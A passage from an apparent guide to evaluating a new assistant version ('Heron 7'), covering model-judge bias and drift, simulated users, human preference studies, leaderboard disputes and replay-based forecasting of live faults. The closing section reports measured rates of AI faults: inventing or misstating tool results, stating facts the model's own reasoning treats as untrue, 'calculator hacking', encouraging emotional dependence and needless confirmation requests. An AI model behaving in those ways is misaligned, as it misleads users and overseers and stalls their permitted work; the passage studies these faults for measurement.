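Evidence that judges favour their own model family is also mixed. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges that handle both images and text tended to give their own outputs higher scores. In *Judging the Judges*, judges did not consistently prefer models from their own family. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) explains that this is hard to settle, since a model may prefer its own text because that text is better.

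Human choices on the same pairs help to separate the two explanations. If people choose a model's answers 55% of the time and a judge from the same family chooses them 65% of the time, something other than quality must explain the extra ten points. Family bias should largely cancel out when the team compares Heron 6 with Heron 7, if they share a base model. It is a bigger risk in comparisons with a competitor.

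### Correcting the judge's average

A team can keep an imperfect judge and correct its average with a small sample that people have labelled:

corrected pass rate = judge's rate on all answers + (people's rate − judge's rate) on the labelled sample

Suppose the judge passes 91% of 10,000 Heron 7 answers. People label a random 400 of them and pass 85%, while the judge passes 90% of the same 400. The corrected rate is 91 + (85 − 90), or 86%. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference.

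The correction removes the judge's average bias, but it improves precision only if the judge is accurate enough. If the judge makes mistakes at the rates in the table of 100 answers, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. The 400 human labels alone would give 1.8, so the judge adds no precision. If the judge wrongly passed 4% of answers and wrongly failed 1%, the standard error would be 1.2 points, about as precise as 950 human labels. The team also needs a separate sample of human labels for each version, because a judge that is biased against short answers makes different errors on Heron 7 than on Heron 6.

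### When the judge itself changes

Companies also replace their judge models, which can change scores even when the assistant stays the same. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of several models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by about 0.7 standard deviations. A newer judge is therefore not reliably stricter or more lenient.

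A change in the average score is the easiest to correct, because the team can adjust the scores. Replacing Gemma 3 with Gemma 4 also changed the ranking. It replaced 39% of the proposals in the top 30%, which was 35 percentage points more than reruns of a single version did. Adjusting the old scores cannot reproduce the new ranking, so the team has to score the old items again. Mistral Small 3.2 had a worse problem, giving 93% of the proposals the same score even though it wrote a specific critique of each one. Zhang and Yang advise against using such a judge, but the fault depended on the task, and the same model could still tell good code reviews from bad ones.

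The shifts may be different for conversation. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) used assistant answers that people had already rated. Switching the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash raised average scores by up to 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. Keeping the model but giving it a stricter prompt lowered them by up to 0.15. Either shift could easily be larger than the real difference between Heron 6 and Heron 7.

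Li's remedy is a fixed reference set of 200 answers with human ratings, which the team sets aside before monitoring starts. After every fifth live answer, the current judge rescores one of the 200. Changes to the assistant can't affect these old answers, so a lasting change in their scores must come from the judge. If the reference scores trigger an alarm before the live scores do, or soon afterwards, the team attributes the change to the judge.

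In simulated streams of 1,200 assistant answers, this method detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. With only 50 reference answers and one check after every 20 live answers, it detected the switch in four runs. When Li made the judge much harsher, the method with the smaller reference set wrongly attributed the change to the assistant in 48 of 60 runs, because the live scores triggered their alarm long before the reference scores did.

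Every few weeks, Dropbox staff label recent outputs by hand, measure how often the judge agrees with their labels, and change the judge's prompt or model if it has drifted. For each release, engineers also manually review 5% to 10% of the regression suite. New samples reflect what users currently ask, but a fall in agreement could mean either that the judge changed or that the questions got harder. A frozen set of samples distinguishes between these causes but slowly goes out of date, so Heron's team would benefit from keeping both.

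### How a simulated user works

Even a perfect judge of single answers would miss faults that develop over a conversation. To find these before release, a team can have a second language model play the user:

1. The team gives the simulator a goal and some facts. For example, a tenant wants a letter demanding a deposit back, and knows that the lease ended in March but will mention this only if asked.
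2. It adds a persona. This tenant types short messages with mistakes and gets annoyed by repeated questions.
3. The simulator writes an opening message, Heron 7 answers, and the simulator writes its next message in response.
4. A stopping rule ends the conversation when the tenant has a usable letter, gives up, or has sent ten messages.
5. A judge grades the whole conversation.

A conversation with a simulated user shows whether Heron 7 asks for a missing date, remembers it six turns later and accepts a correction. It can also show that a short first draft, which might score well alone, needs four rounds of repair. Replaying a recorded conversation can't fully show this, because the recorded user's later messages don't respond to the new draft.

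The simulated user needs limits, or it may invent new demands and make conversations hard to compare. *PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a test of programming assistants, fixes every requirement in advance and uses a separate control program to decide when the simulated user may reveal each one. For example, a simulated student might first ask for working code and then, after receiving it, ask for an explanation.

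### Simulated users compared with people

The most encouraging evidence comes from *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), which collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine assistants, about half on mathematics problems and half on writing documents. The people rated each assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the user on the same tasks, and a model judge rated the assistants.

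With a basic prompt, the simulated maths students wrote about 90 words per message, while people wrote about 16. The researchers then gave the simulator profiles drawn from the real conversations, describing traits such as message length and how people gave feedback. The simulated messages shrank to about 24 words, and the correlation between simulated and human ratings rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing. A simulated tutoring conversation cost $0.09, compared with $5.33 for a human one.

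The judge causes some of the remaining disagreement. When it read the real tutoring conversations, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.83, not much above the 0.77 with simulated users. But the main correlations were calculated from only 27 averages, each for one assistant at one difficulty level or on one type of document. The profiles also came from the same conversations that supplied the human ratings, so a simulator might do worse with new users.

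A larger problem for Heron is that good assistants get nearly identical scores. When Dou and colleagues used their best simulators to test 18 assistants on writing, 17 had average interaction ratings between 8.82 and 9.10. A correlation across assistants of very different quality is weak evidence that the method can distinguish two versions of the same assistant.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users are easier to serve than real ones. The researchers gave 165 customer-service tasks to 451 people and to 31 models playing the customer, all talking to the same assistant. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulated customers.

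The simulated customers tended to give all their details at once and rarely got angry. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulated customers also gave higher ratings than people did, and GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Telling GPT-5-mini how people behave made some of its habits more human but lowered its overall similarity score from 70.9 to 64.6. The human participants were themselves paid to play a role, so customers with real money at stake may be even less patient.

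An assistant's success rate can also depend on which model simulates the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the assistant and changed only the model playing the customer. The success rate rose from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers also compared simulated customers with people on 18 tasks. On moderately hard tasks, where the assistant succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where all five simulated runs had failed, it succeeded with people 31% of the time. The researchers chose these tasks because of those failures, so part of this gap is a selection effect. The simulation was also less accurate for some groups, with an average error of 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English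 and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

These results are compatible with those in *SimulatorArena*. A simulator that makes tasks easier for every assistant by the same amount inflates their scores but can still rank them correctly. The ranking goes wrong when the versions differ in how they handle behaviour that the simulator gets wrong. If Heron 7 has stopped asking clarifying questions, a simulated user who volunteers every detail will not expose the fault. Heron's team could have people complete a small set of the same tasks and check whether the resulting ranking matches the simulator's.

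### Nubank's simulation screen

Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, uses simulated customers to decide which changes to its card-support assistants to test live. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The team states what a change should improve and sets a criterion in advance. It then runs the live version and the candidate against the same mix of simulated customers, and model judges grade the conversations. When the assistant tries to use a tool, for example to order a replacement card, the simulator supplies an invented but consistent result, so no real account is affected.

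To check the simulator, the team compared four past versions, using 250 simulated and 1,000 real conversations for each. The table gives the average failure rate over five checks.

| Version | Simulated customers | Real customers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| 2 | 55.6% | 43.7% |
| 3 | 33.8% | 36.3% |
| 4 | 30.3% | 29.7% |

The simulation ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. The correlation was 0.74, but with only four versions, unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about a quarter of the time. A simpler simulator, which prompted a model directly, had a correlation of −0.09 and ranked the best version last. The better simulator was still unrealistic in obvious ways. Its customers wrote a median of 111 words per conversation, compared with 19 for real customers.

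Nubank then used the screen on a new assistant that handled more kinds of card requests. Of four revisions, only one reduced unnecessary transfers to human staff, from 22.4% to 16.0% of simulated conversations. In a live A/B test against the older assistant, this revision raised the share of customers who finished without asking for a person by 4.9 percentage points. Customer satisfaction, measured as the percentage who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not, rose by 36.7 points. These gains include the effect of the new assistant's wider abilities, so they don't show how much the screen contributed.

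The second trial is more informative about the screen. The team tested 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and chose an open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. In simulation, this model failed a check on retrieving information 35.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the model in use. Engineers reduced these failures by changing the prompt. In the live test, the share of customers who finished without asking for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points, with no clear change in satisfaction.

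Speed was the other benefit. A batch of 100 conversations took less than ten minutes, and the new assistant went through five versions in 22 days, while ten versions of the older one had taken 212 days. The two projects differed in other ways, so simulation may not explain all of the difference in speed. Two of the paper's authors also work for the company that makes the simulator. The paper reports live tests only for candidates that passed the screen, so it is unclear how many good ones the screen rejected.

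## Human preference studies before release

Heron 7 has passed its nightly tests, and the model judge rates it above Heron 6. But the judge only approximates human preferences, so before release the team asks people to choose between answers from the two versions.

### Setting up a blind comparison

A sound study takes six steps:

1. Draw a random sample of prompts from recent conversations and remove personal details. Prompts that staff make up show only what staff expect people to ask.
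2. Have both versions answer every prompt, with the system prompt and settings that users would get.
3. Hide the version names, show both answers in the same layout, and let a random draw decide which one appears on the left.
4. Choose the raters, and limit how many comparisons each person may make.
5. Ask everyone the same question, such as "Which answer would you rather receive?", and decide whether raters may declare a tie.
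6. Write down the number of comparisons, the main measure and the treatment of ties before anyone sees a result.

Teams that skip the last step can easily find a difference that isn't real. If the two versions are equally good, and the team checks the results at five evenly spaced points and stops as soon as a difference is significant at the 5% level, it will find a false difference about 14% of the time. Hiding the names doesn't make a study perfectly blind, because a regular user may recognise Heron 6 by its long answers.

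*Command A* (2025), the technical report on a model from the company Cohere, describes a study of this kind. Annotators see one prompt and two answers in random order. They score each answer from 1 to 5, label common faults if they wish, and then choose one of five verdicts from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Cohere counts strong and weak preferences equally and gives half a win for a tie:

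win rate = (wins + 0.5 × ties)/(wins + ties + losses)

The tie rule can change the result a lot. If 1,000 comparisons produce 200 wins for Heron 7, 150 losses and 650 ties, its win rate is 52.5% by Cohere's formula but 57.1% if the team leaves out the ties. Tie rates this high occur in practice. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), paid participants talked to two anonymous models side by side. They declared a tie 10% of the time when asked for an overall winner, but 65% of the time when asked about trust, ethics and safety, perhaps because most ordinary conversations never test a model's safety.

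The wording of the question matters too. In *ACUTE-EVAL*, Li, Weston and Roller (2019) showed people a conversation with a weak chatbot beside one between two humans, and tried several questions about which speaker was more interesting. Agreement was 87% when people were told in the question that one speaker was interesting and one was boring, and 71% when they were asked who would be more fun to talk to. Only about 20 people answered each question, so the gap is three or four people. It is still a good reason to test the wording before paying for thousands of answers.

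Li, Weston and Roller also used simple safeguards that still make sense. Each worker's first comparison had a known answer, and the researchers excluded everyone who got it wrong. They also excluded workers who never gave a reason for a choice. The researchers then compared a model with itself and checked that the result was close to 50%. Heron's team could run the same check with two sets of answers from Heron 6.

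### Turning win rates into scores

A win rate is enough to compare two versions. With several candidates and a competitor, some pairs may never meet, and a version can have a high win rate merely because it faced weak opponents. The Bradley-Terry model solves this by giving each version a strength, β, and assuming that

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

A program then finds the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. Only differences between strengths matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, describe the usual way of reporting strengths, which Compar:IA, a model comparison site run by the French government, also uses:

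score = 1,000 + 400 × β/ln 10

On this scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If there are no ties and the win rate is p, the lead is 400 × log₁₀(p/(1 − p)). If people prefer Heron 7 to Heron 6 in 55% of comparisons, the odds are 55 to 45, or about 1.22, and Heron 7 leads by about 35 points.

The model can also predict the results of comparisons nobody has made. If Heron 6 beats a competitor 60% of the time, it leads by 70 points. Heron 7 should then lead the competitor by 105 points and win 65% of the time. This prediction assumes preferences are consistent across opponents. It could fail if people choose Heron 7 over Heron 6 for its warmth but judge both against the competitor on accuracy.

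Petrova and colleagues use an extension that includes ties. For an advantage η, the chances of a win, a tie and a loss are proportional to e^η, ν and e^−η, where ν measures how readily people declare a tie on a particular question. For two equally good versions, the tie rate is ν/(2 + ν), so ν = 0.22 gives 10% ties and ν = 3.7 gives 65%.

### How many comparisons are enough

The team first decides on the smallest difference that would matter. Suppose it wants an 80% chance of detecting that difference (80% power) with a test at the 5% level. If the true win rate is p, the number of independent comparisons without ties is

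n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))²/(p − 0.5)²

The team needs about 4,900 comparisons to detect a win rate of 52% (about 1.96 divided by 0.0004) and about 780 to detect one of 55%. Halving the margin over 50% roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

Comparisons by the same person are not independent. A rater who likes short answers will tend to keep choosing Heron 7, so their tenth choice adds less information than a new rater's first. If each rater makes m judgements, and any two judgements by the same rater have a correlation of ρ, the team has to multiply the number of comparisons, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten judgements per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.45, and 4,900 comparisons become about 7,100.

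| True win rate | Score difference | Independent comparisons, 80% power | Independent comparisons, 90% power | Ten per rater, correlation 0.05, 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 14 points | 4,900 | 6,600 | 7,100 |
| 55% | 35 points | 780 | 1,050 | 1,130 |
| 60% | 70 points | 190 | 260 | 280 |

Asking the same people for more judgements can't make up for having too few people. With a correlation of 0.05, 65 raters can't provide more information than 1,300 independent comparisons (65/0.05), however many judgements they make. Detecting a 52% win rate would take at least 245 raters, and far more if each makes only ten judgements. An evaluation at Cohere has 800 samples and about 65 raters, or roughly 12 judgements each. If the same correlation applied there, the 800 judgements would be equivalent to about 510 independent ones, enough to detect a win rate of about 56%.

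The team needs even more comparisons if it leaves out ties. To get 4,900 usable comparisons, it has to collect about 5,400 if 10% are ties and 14,000 if 65% are. Comparing whole conversations also takes time. Participants in the study by Petrova and colleagues needed about 15 minutes per comparison and earned £9 an hour, so 7,100 comparisons would cost about £16,000 in pay alone.

Small studies often end without a clear winner, and teams may wrongly conclude that the versions are equally good. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) argues that many inconclusive studies had too few judgements. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site, 17.6% had win rates within ten percentage points of 50%. By Lee's formula for 90% power, n = 2.63/(p − 0.5)², where p is the win rate, a study needs at least 263 votes for any such pair.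 Reporting a confidence interval is more informative than calling a result inconclusive. If Heron 7 wins 51% of 2,400 independent comparisons, the 95% interval is 49% to 53%, which rules out a large loss.

Lee suggests starting with a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements and using its win rate to calculate the full sample. This is risky because a pilot of 50 that gives 56% is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 42% to 70%, and the required sample varies enormously over that range. It is safer to base the calculation on the smallest difference that would change the team's decision. Lee's result on choosing prompts is more useful to Heron's team. When a preference is spread across many kinds of prompt, no method of selecting prompts does much better than sampling them in proportion to their use.

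### Answers, turns or whole conversations

In the cheapest format, raters compare two answers to the same prompt, after the same earlier conversation. This works well for differences visible in one answer, such as tone. It can't show whether Heron 7 later repeats itself or forgets a correction, because the conversation ends after those answers.

In *ACUTE-EVAL*, people compared two complete conversations, ignoring the human side of each. The raters did not take part in the conversations, so the researchers could reuse old transcripts as a baseline for new models. They also tried transcripts in which a chatbot talked to itself. These cost less and gave results that agreed well with those from human conversations, but they contain no person whose needs the chatbot has to understand.

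In a third format, the rater talks to the assistant and chooses between two answers at every turn. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared this format with the others on chatbots from the BlenderBot family. The table shows how often people preferred one large chatbot to three alternatives. In the last two columns, raters saw one chatbot at a time, and the researchers calculated win rates from their separate ratings.

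| Difference between the chatbots | Choice at every turn | Choice between conversations | Each answer rated separately | Each conversation rated separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum answer length | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Model size | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| Training on dialogue | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

No format was best for every comparison. Having raters choose between replies at every turn gave the clearest result against a model without dialogue training, whose replies often made little sense in context. People probably notice this more easily during a conversation than when reading a transcript. Side-by-side formats were much better at detecting the difference in length, perhaps because the longer answer is obvious when both are on the screen.

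The first column gives the share of conversations in which the large chatbot won more turns than its rival, ignoring the opening turn. Counting conversations instead of turns makes differences look larger. For dialogue training, the chatbot won 93% of conversations but only 82% of individual turns. Each result in that column also comes from only about 40 conversations, so the differences in the row for model size could easily be chance. Earlier work had also found no significant difference between the two models in that row, so a higher win rate there isn't proof of a better format.

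Separate ratings also varied so much from day to day that Smith and colleagues had to collect ratings for all four chatbots at the same time. Heron's team therefore shouldn't compare new ratings of Heron 7 with last year's ratings of Heron 6.

Newer evidence from law also favours direct comparison. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write documents at three intended levels of quality for 30 legal tasks. Practising lawyers compared some in pairs and scored others against a detailed rubric. Pairwise choices matched the intended order 67% of the time, compared with 54% for rubric scores, and took less than half as long. But each level came from a different prompt, so the lawyers may have responded partly to side effects of the prompts, such as extra length. They also judged documents rather than conversations, and a pairwise choice doesn't explain what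 was wrong with the losing answer.

### Keeping the history neutral

When raters choose an answer at every turn, researchers must decide which answer stays in the conversation. Smith and colleagues kept the one the rater chose, which favours the version that is already winning. If Heron 7 wins 60% of turns, it will have written about three of the five answers before the sixth turn, so Heron 6 will have to continue a conversation in the other version's style more often than Heron 7 will. The rule also removes bad answers before they can cause problems in later turns.

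Random continuation avoids the first problem:

1. The rater writes a message, and both versions answer it after reading the same history.
2. The rater chooses the better answer, and the program records the choice.
3. The program picks one of the two answers at random, whichever the rater preferred, and adds it to the history.
4. The rater replies to that answer, and both versions continue from there.

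Each version now contributes half of the history on average, and half of the rejected answers stay in the conversation. The rater therefore sometimes has to continue from the worse answer, and the history is a mixture that no real user would see. After five turns, the chance that all five answers came from the same version is only one in sixteen, so this format can't properly test habits that build up over a conversation. Meta's raters also compare two answers at every turn, and Meta follows these comparisons with live tests (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026, *CharacterFlywheel*).

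Petrova and colleagues sent each of the participant's messages to both models and kept a separate history for each, so a model's mistakes stayed in its own conversation and could affect its later replies. But one message can't always suit both conversations. If Heron 7 asks when the lease ended while Heron 6 drafts the letter, the user's next message will probably fit only one of them. Heron's team could use random continuation to compare tone, and separate full conversations to test memory and clarifying questions.

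### Benchmarks compared with people's ratings of voice assistants

People can also rate assistants one at a time after using them, and researchers can check benchmark scores against these ratings. For *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) collected 776 ten-minute conversations with seven voice assistants. Each participant talked to one randomly assigned assistant, either freely or with a task such as booking a flight, and then rated it from 1 to 6. They also tested the underlying models on about 16,000 benchmark items from 40 tasks.

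Average satisfaction and benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.85. This is encouraging for rough comparisons, but with seven models the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.98. Without Ultravox, which was last on both measures, the correlation falls to about 0.72.

The benchmarks were less useful for choosing between good assistants. GPT-4o Audio and Qwen3-Omni both scored 0.575, but people rated GPT-4o Audio 4.98 on average and Qwen3-Omni 4.21. A version of GPT-4o mini with separate speech software scored 0.498, yet people rated it above Qwen3-Omni.

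Participants' comments help explain the gap. Robotic speech appeared in 43% of complaints, stilted conversation in 19%, excessive length in 17%, and poor speech recognition in only 9%. A benchmark that scores answers for correctness can easily miss the first three problems. Even so, ratings of task effectiveness and answer quality correlated more closely with overall satisfaction than ratings of naturalness did.

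Gan and colleagues then trained a statistical model to predict satisfaction from 100 selected benchmark items and reached a correlation of 0.98. They warn that this figure is inflated because each test included six assistants whose ratings the model had used in training. The result doesn't show that a team can replace its human study with those 100 items.

### Whose preference the study measures

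Heron's team can ask crowd workers, experts or its own users. Crowd workers are available within hours, but they usually judge answers to problems they don't have themselves. Smith and colleagues explain that experts often agree with crowd workers on which model is better, but experts agree more with each other and detect differences more readily. Experts matter most where a pleasant answer may be wrong. For example, a crowd worker may prefer Heron 7's short, friendly advice about a medicine without noticing that it leaves out the maximum dose.

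Expert judgements are expensive. Yang and colleagues valued the lawyers' time at $48,500 for about 3,100 judgements, or roughly $16 each. To spend less, Heron's team could send only its medical, legal and financial prompts to experts and give the rest to crowd workers.

Actual users know what they wanted better than the other two groups can. But users who volunteer for a study may be unusually keen on Heron, and may prefer Heron 6 simply because they are used to it. None of the three groups can tell from a quick comparison whether an answer will leave the user better off.

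An average can also hide disagreement between groups. Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain and balanced them by age, ethnicity and politics. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among British people aged 55 and over. All three researchers work for Prolific, which recruits such participants commercially and so benefits from the conclusion that balanced panels matter. The size of the age effect is still a good reason to check whether groups rank models differently.

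Reweighting can adjust a panel's results to match the mix of the assistant's users. Suppose Heron 7 wins 57% of comparisons among people under 35, 51% among those aged 35 to 54, and 45% among older people. A panel with equal numbers from each group gives a win rate of 51%. If 50% of Heron 7's users are under 35, 30% are 35 to 54, and 20% are older, the reweighted win rate is 52.8%. If the youngest and oldest shares were reversed, the same comparisons would give 49.2%, and Heron 7 would lose.

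### Length and formatting

Human raters often prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers. *BA-DPO* (2026) analyses MultiPref, a collection of human choices between pairs of answers. When one answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the other, the longer one won 73% of the time. When only one answer contained formatting such as headings or bold text, it won about 2.7 times as often as the other.

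These figures alone don't prove bias, because a longer answer may contain more useful information. Zilinskas and colleagues tried to separate the effects using about 127,000 votes from Compar:IA. They added differences in length, formatting and vocabulary to the Bradley-Terry model, so that each feature's estimate accounted for the others and for which model wrote the answer. An increase of one standard deviation raised the odds of winning by 8% for length, 11% for bold text and 17% for variety of vocabulary. The increase for bold text would turn an even contest into a 52.6% win rate, a larger difference than the one that takes 4,900 comparisons to detect.

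The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. Adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from third to 24th. But the researchers found no evidence from outside benchmarks that the adjusted ranking measured ability better than the unadjusted one, so they recommend publishing both. They also couldn't identify people who voted repeatedly, which probably makes their margins of error too small.

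Annotators don't always prefer longer answers. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of role-playing, the longer answer won only 51% of the time. The answers were short, and annotators had detailed criteria and had to justify every choice. Any of these conditions could explain the result, but Heron's team could easily copy the detailed criteria and the required justifications.

If the team relied only on a length-adjusted win rate for Heron 7, it would be measuring the wrong thing. Suppose Heron 7 wins 48% of all comparisons and 54% of those in which both answers have similar lengths. The second figure suggests that people like something else about the new version, perhaps its warmth. But users will receive the shorter answers, so the first figure better reflects what the team is about to release. Raters' tastes in length may also differ from users' if raters read dozens of answers for pay while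 users read one because they need it. Only a live test can show whether they do.

### Public leaderboards

Arena, known as Chatbot Arena in 2025, lets anyone enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote. It ranks the models by Bradley-Terry score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these comparisons and argued that Arena's rules favoured a few large companies. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

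Singh and colleagues objected mainly to private testing. Companies could test several unreleased versions under anonymous names and later publish a score only for the one they released. The researchers identified 27 versions that Meta tested privately before releasing Llama 4. Choosing the highest of many scores selects partly for luck, as does choosing the top scorer on a benchmark from twenty equally good checkpoints.

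"The Leaderboard Illusion" criticizes Chatbot Arena for letting companies test several models privately and publish only the best score. In the paper's experiment, two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can choose to publish the higher score benefits from this noise.

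The two sides disagreed more sharply about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues reported a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, but elsewhere in the paper gave about 50 points for twenty. Arena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. A rough calculation supports Arena's estimate if the versions are equally good. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about six points, and the highest of 50 such scores would be about 14 points too high on average. New votes after release would gradually remove this error.

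If a company tests 27 different models and releases the one that Arena's voters like best, new votes will not remove any real advantage that model has. Arena regards this as a benefit, because a good benchmark should help companies find their best model, but this is true only if Arena's voters want the same things as the company's users. In an April 2025 statement reproduced by the blogger Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made clearer that the Llama 4 model it had tested was customised for human preference. Arena then added the publicly available version. Willison also criticised Arena's first response to the paper for ignoring the incentive to test dozens of versions and publish only the best score.

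Other parts of the dispute were mostly about definitions. Arena complained that the paper put the share of open models at 8.8%, when Arena's own figure was 40.9%. The lower number covers only fully open-source models. Singh and colleagues' total rises to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure, when it includes models whose weights are public but whose training data or code may not be.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that training a model on Arena data raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a model judge, so the result doesn't prove an equal gain among human voters. The result still suggests that companies with more data from the site can learn what suits its prompts.

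Arena has since changed some of its rules. According to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, a model tested before release now keeps a preliminary score until enough new votes arrive, and Arena publishes a list of the models it has retired from comparisons. The rules still allow companies to test several private versions and receive the results confidentially.

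Heron's makers could use such a leaderboard to see roughly how Heron 7 compares with its competitors, but it is much less useful for choosing between Heron 7 and Heron 6. The scores in the Cohere experiment had margins of about 20 points either way, while a 52% win rate corresponds to a lead of only 14 points. The voters also may not be people who would use Heron.

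## Forecasting live behaviour from replayed conversations

A human preference study shows which version people like better, but it contains too few answers to measure rare faults. Replay is a form of offline evaluation, like a shadow run, and can cover far more answers. The team takes real conversations with Heron 6, has Heron 7 write the next answer in each, and uses model judges to count the faults.

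In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether such counts predict what happens after release. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 releases.

### How replay works

For Heron, the method would have six steps:

1. A program picks user messages at random from recent conversations with Heron 6. It keeps the conversation up to and including each chosen message and deletes the rest.
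2. Heron 7 writes the next answer, with a system prompt and tools as close as possible to those it will have after release.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of fault that are not yet on the team's list.
4. The team adds any new fault to the list, writes a grading prompt for each fault, and stops changing the graders.
5. The graders mark the new answers. The share with a given fault is the forecast of its rate after release.
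6. After release, the same graders mark real answers from Heron 7, and the team compares the two rates.

Suppose a tenant asked Heron 6 for a letter about a deposit, and later asked whether the landlord could deduct money for cleaning. If the program picks the later message, Heron 7 reads the whole exchange, including Heron 6's letter, and answers the cleaning question. Adobe replays conversations mainly to find answers that have changed. OpenAI samples conversations at random, so it can also use the share of faulty answers to estimate how often users will encounter the fault.

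Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of fault. Eleven were forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violence, and nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a search. They compared replay with two simpler ways of forecasting:

- OpenAI's hard-prompt tests consist of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. They cover nine of the 20 faults. To turn a test score into a rate, the researchers fitted a line through the scores and live rates of three earlier models.
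- The no-change forecast assumes that each fault will be as common as it was in the last release.

### Direction and size of the changes

The researchers first checked whether each method correctly predicted if a fault would become more or less common. In 13 cases covered by both replay and the hard-prompt tests, a fault's live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases (92%), and the hard-prompt tests did so in seven (54%). Across all 20 kinds of fault, replay was right for 84% of changes this large.

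Three of the hard-prompt tests' six misses concerned extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer in that test, so the scores tied, and the researchers counted each tie as a miss. Without the extremism cases, replay was right in nine of ten cases and the hard-prompt tests in seven. The ties show a weakness of small fixed tests, but the gap between replay's 92% and the hard-prompt tests' 54% overstates the difference for faults that both methods can detect. With small changes included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the hard-prompt tests in 16.

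OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports 60 forecasts of exact rates, 20 for each of three releases. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

Much of this accuracy arises because some faults are always common and others always rare. Based on the published rates, replay's forecasts for GPT-5.4 have a correlation of about 0.88 with the live rates, but using GPT-5.2's old rates as the forecast does almost as well, at 0.87. The median error is about 1.5 times for both. A high correlation is therefore not evidence that replay adds anything to what the team already knows from its live product.

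### Where the forecasts failed

Before seeing the live results for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered a formal comparison. If K of N live answers have a fault and the forecast rate is p, the penalty is

penalty = −(K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p))/N

A lower penalty means that the forecast gave the observed count a higher probability. On average, replay did no better than the no-change forecast (p = 0.66). It had the lower penalty for 11 of the 20 faults, but some of its misses brought large penalties. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 answers.

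| Fault | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

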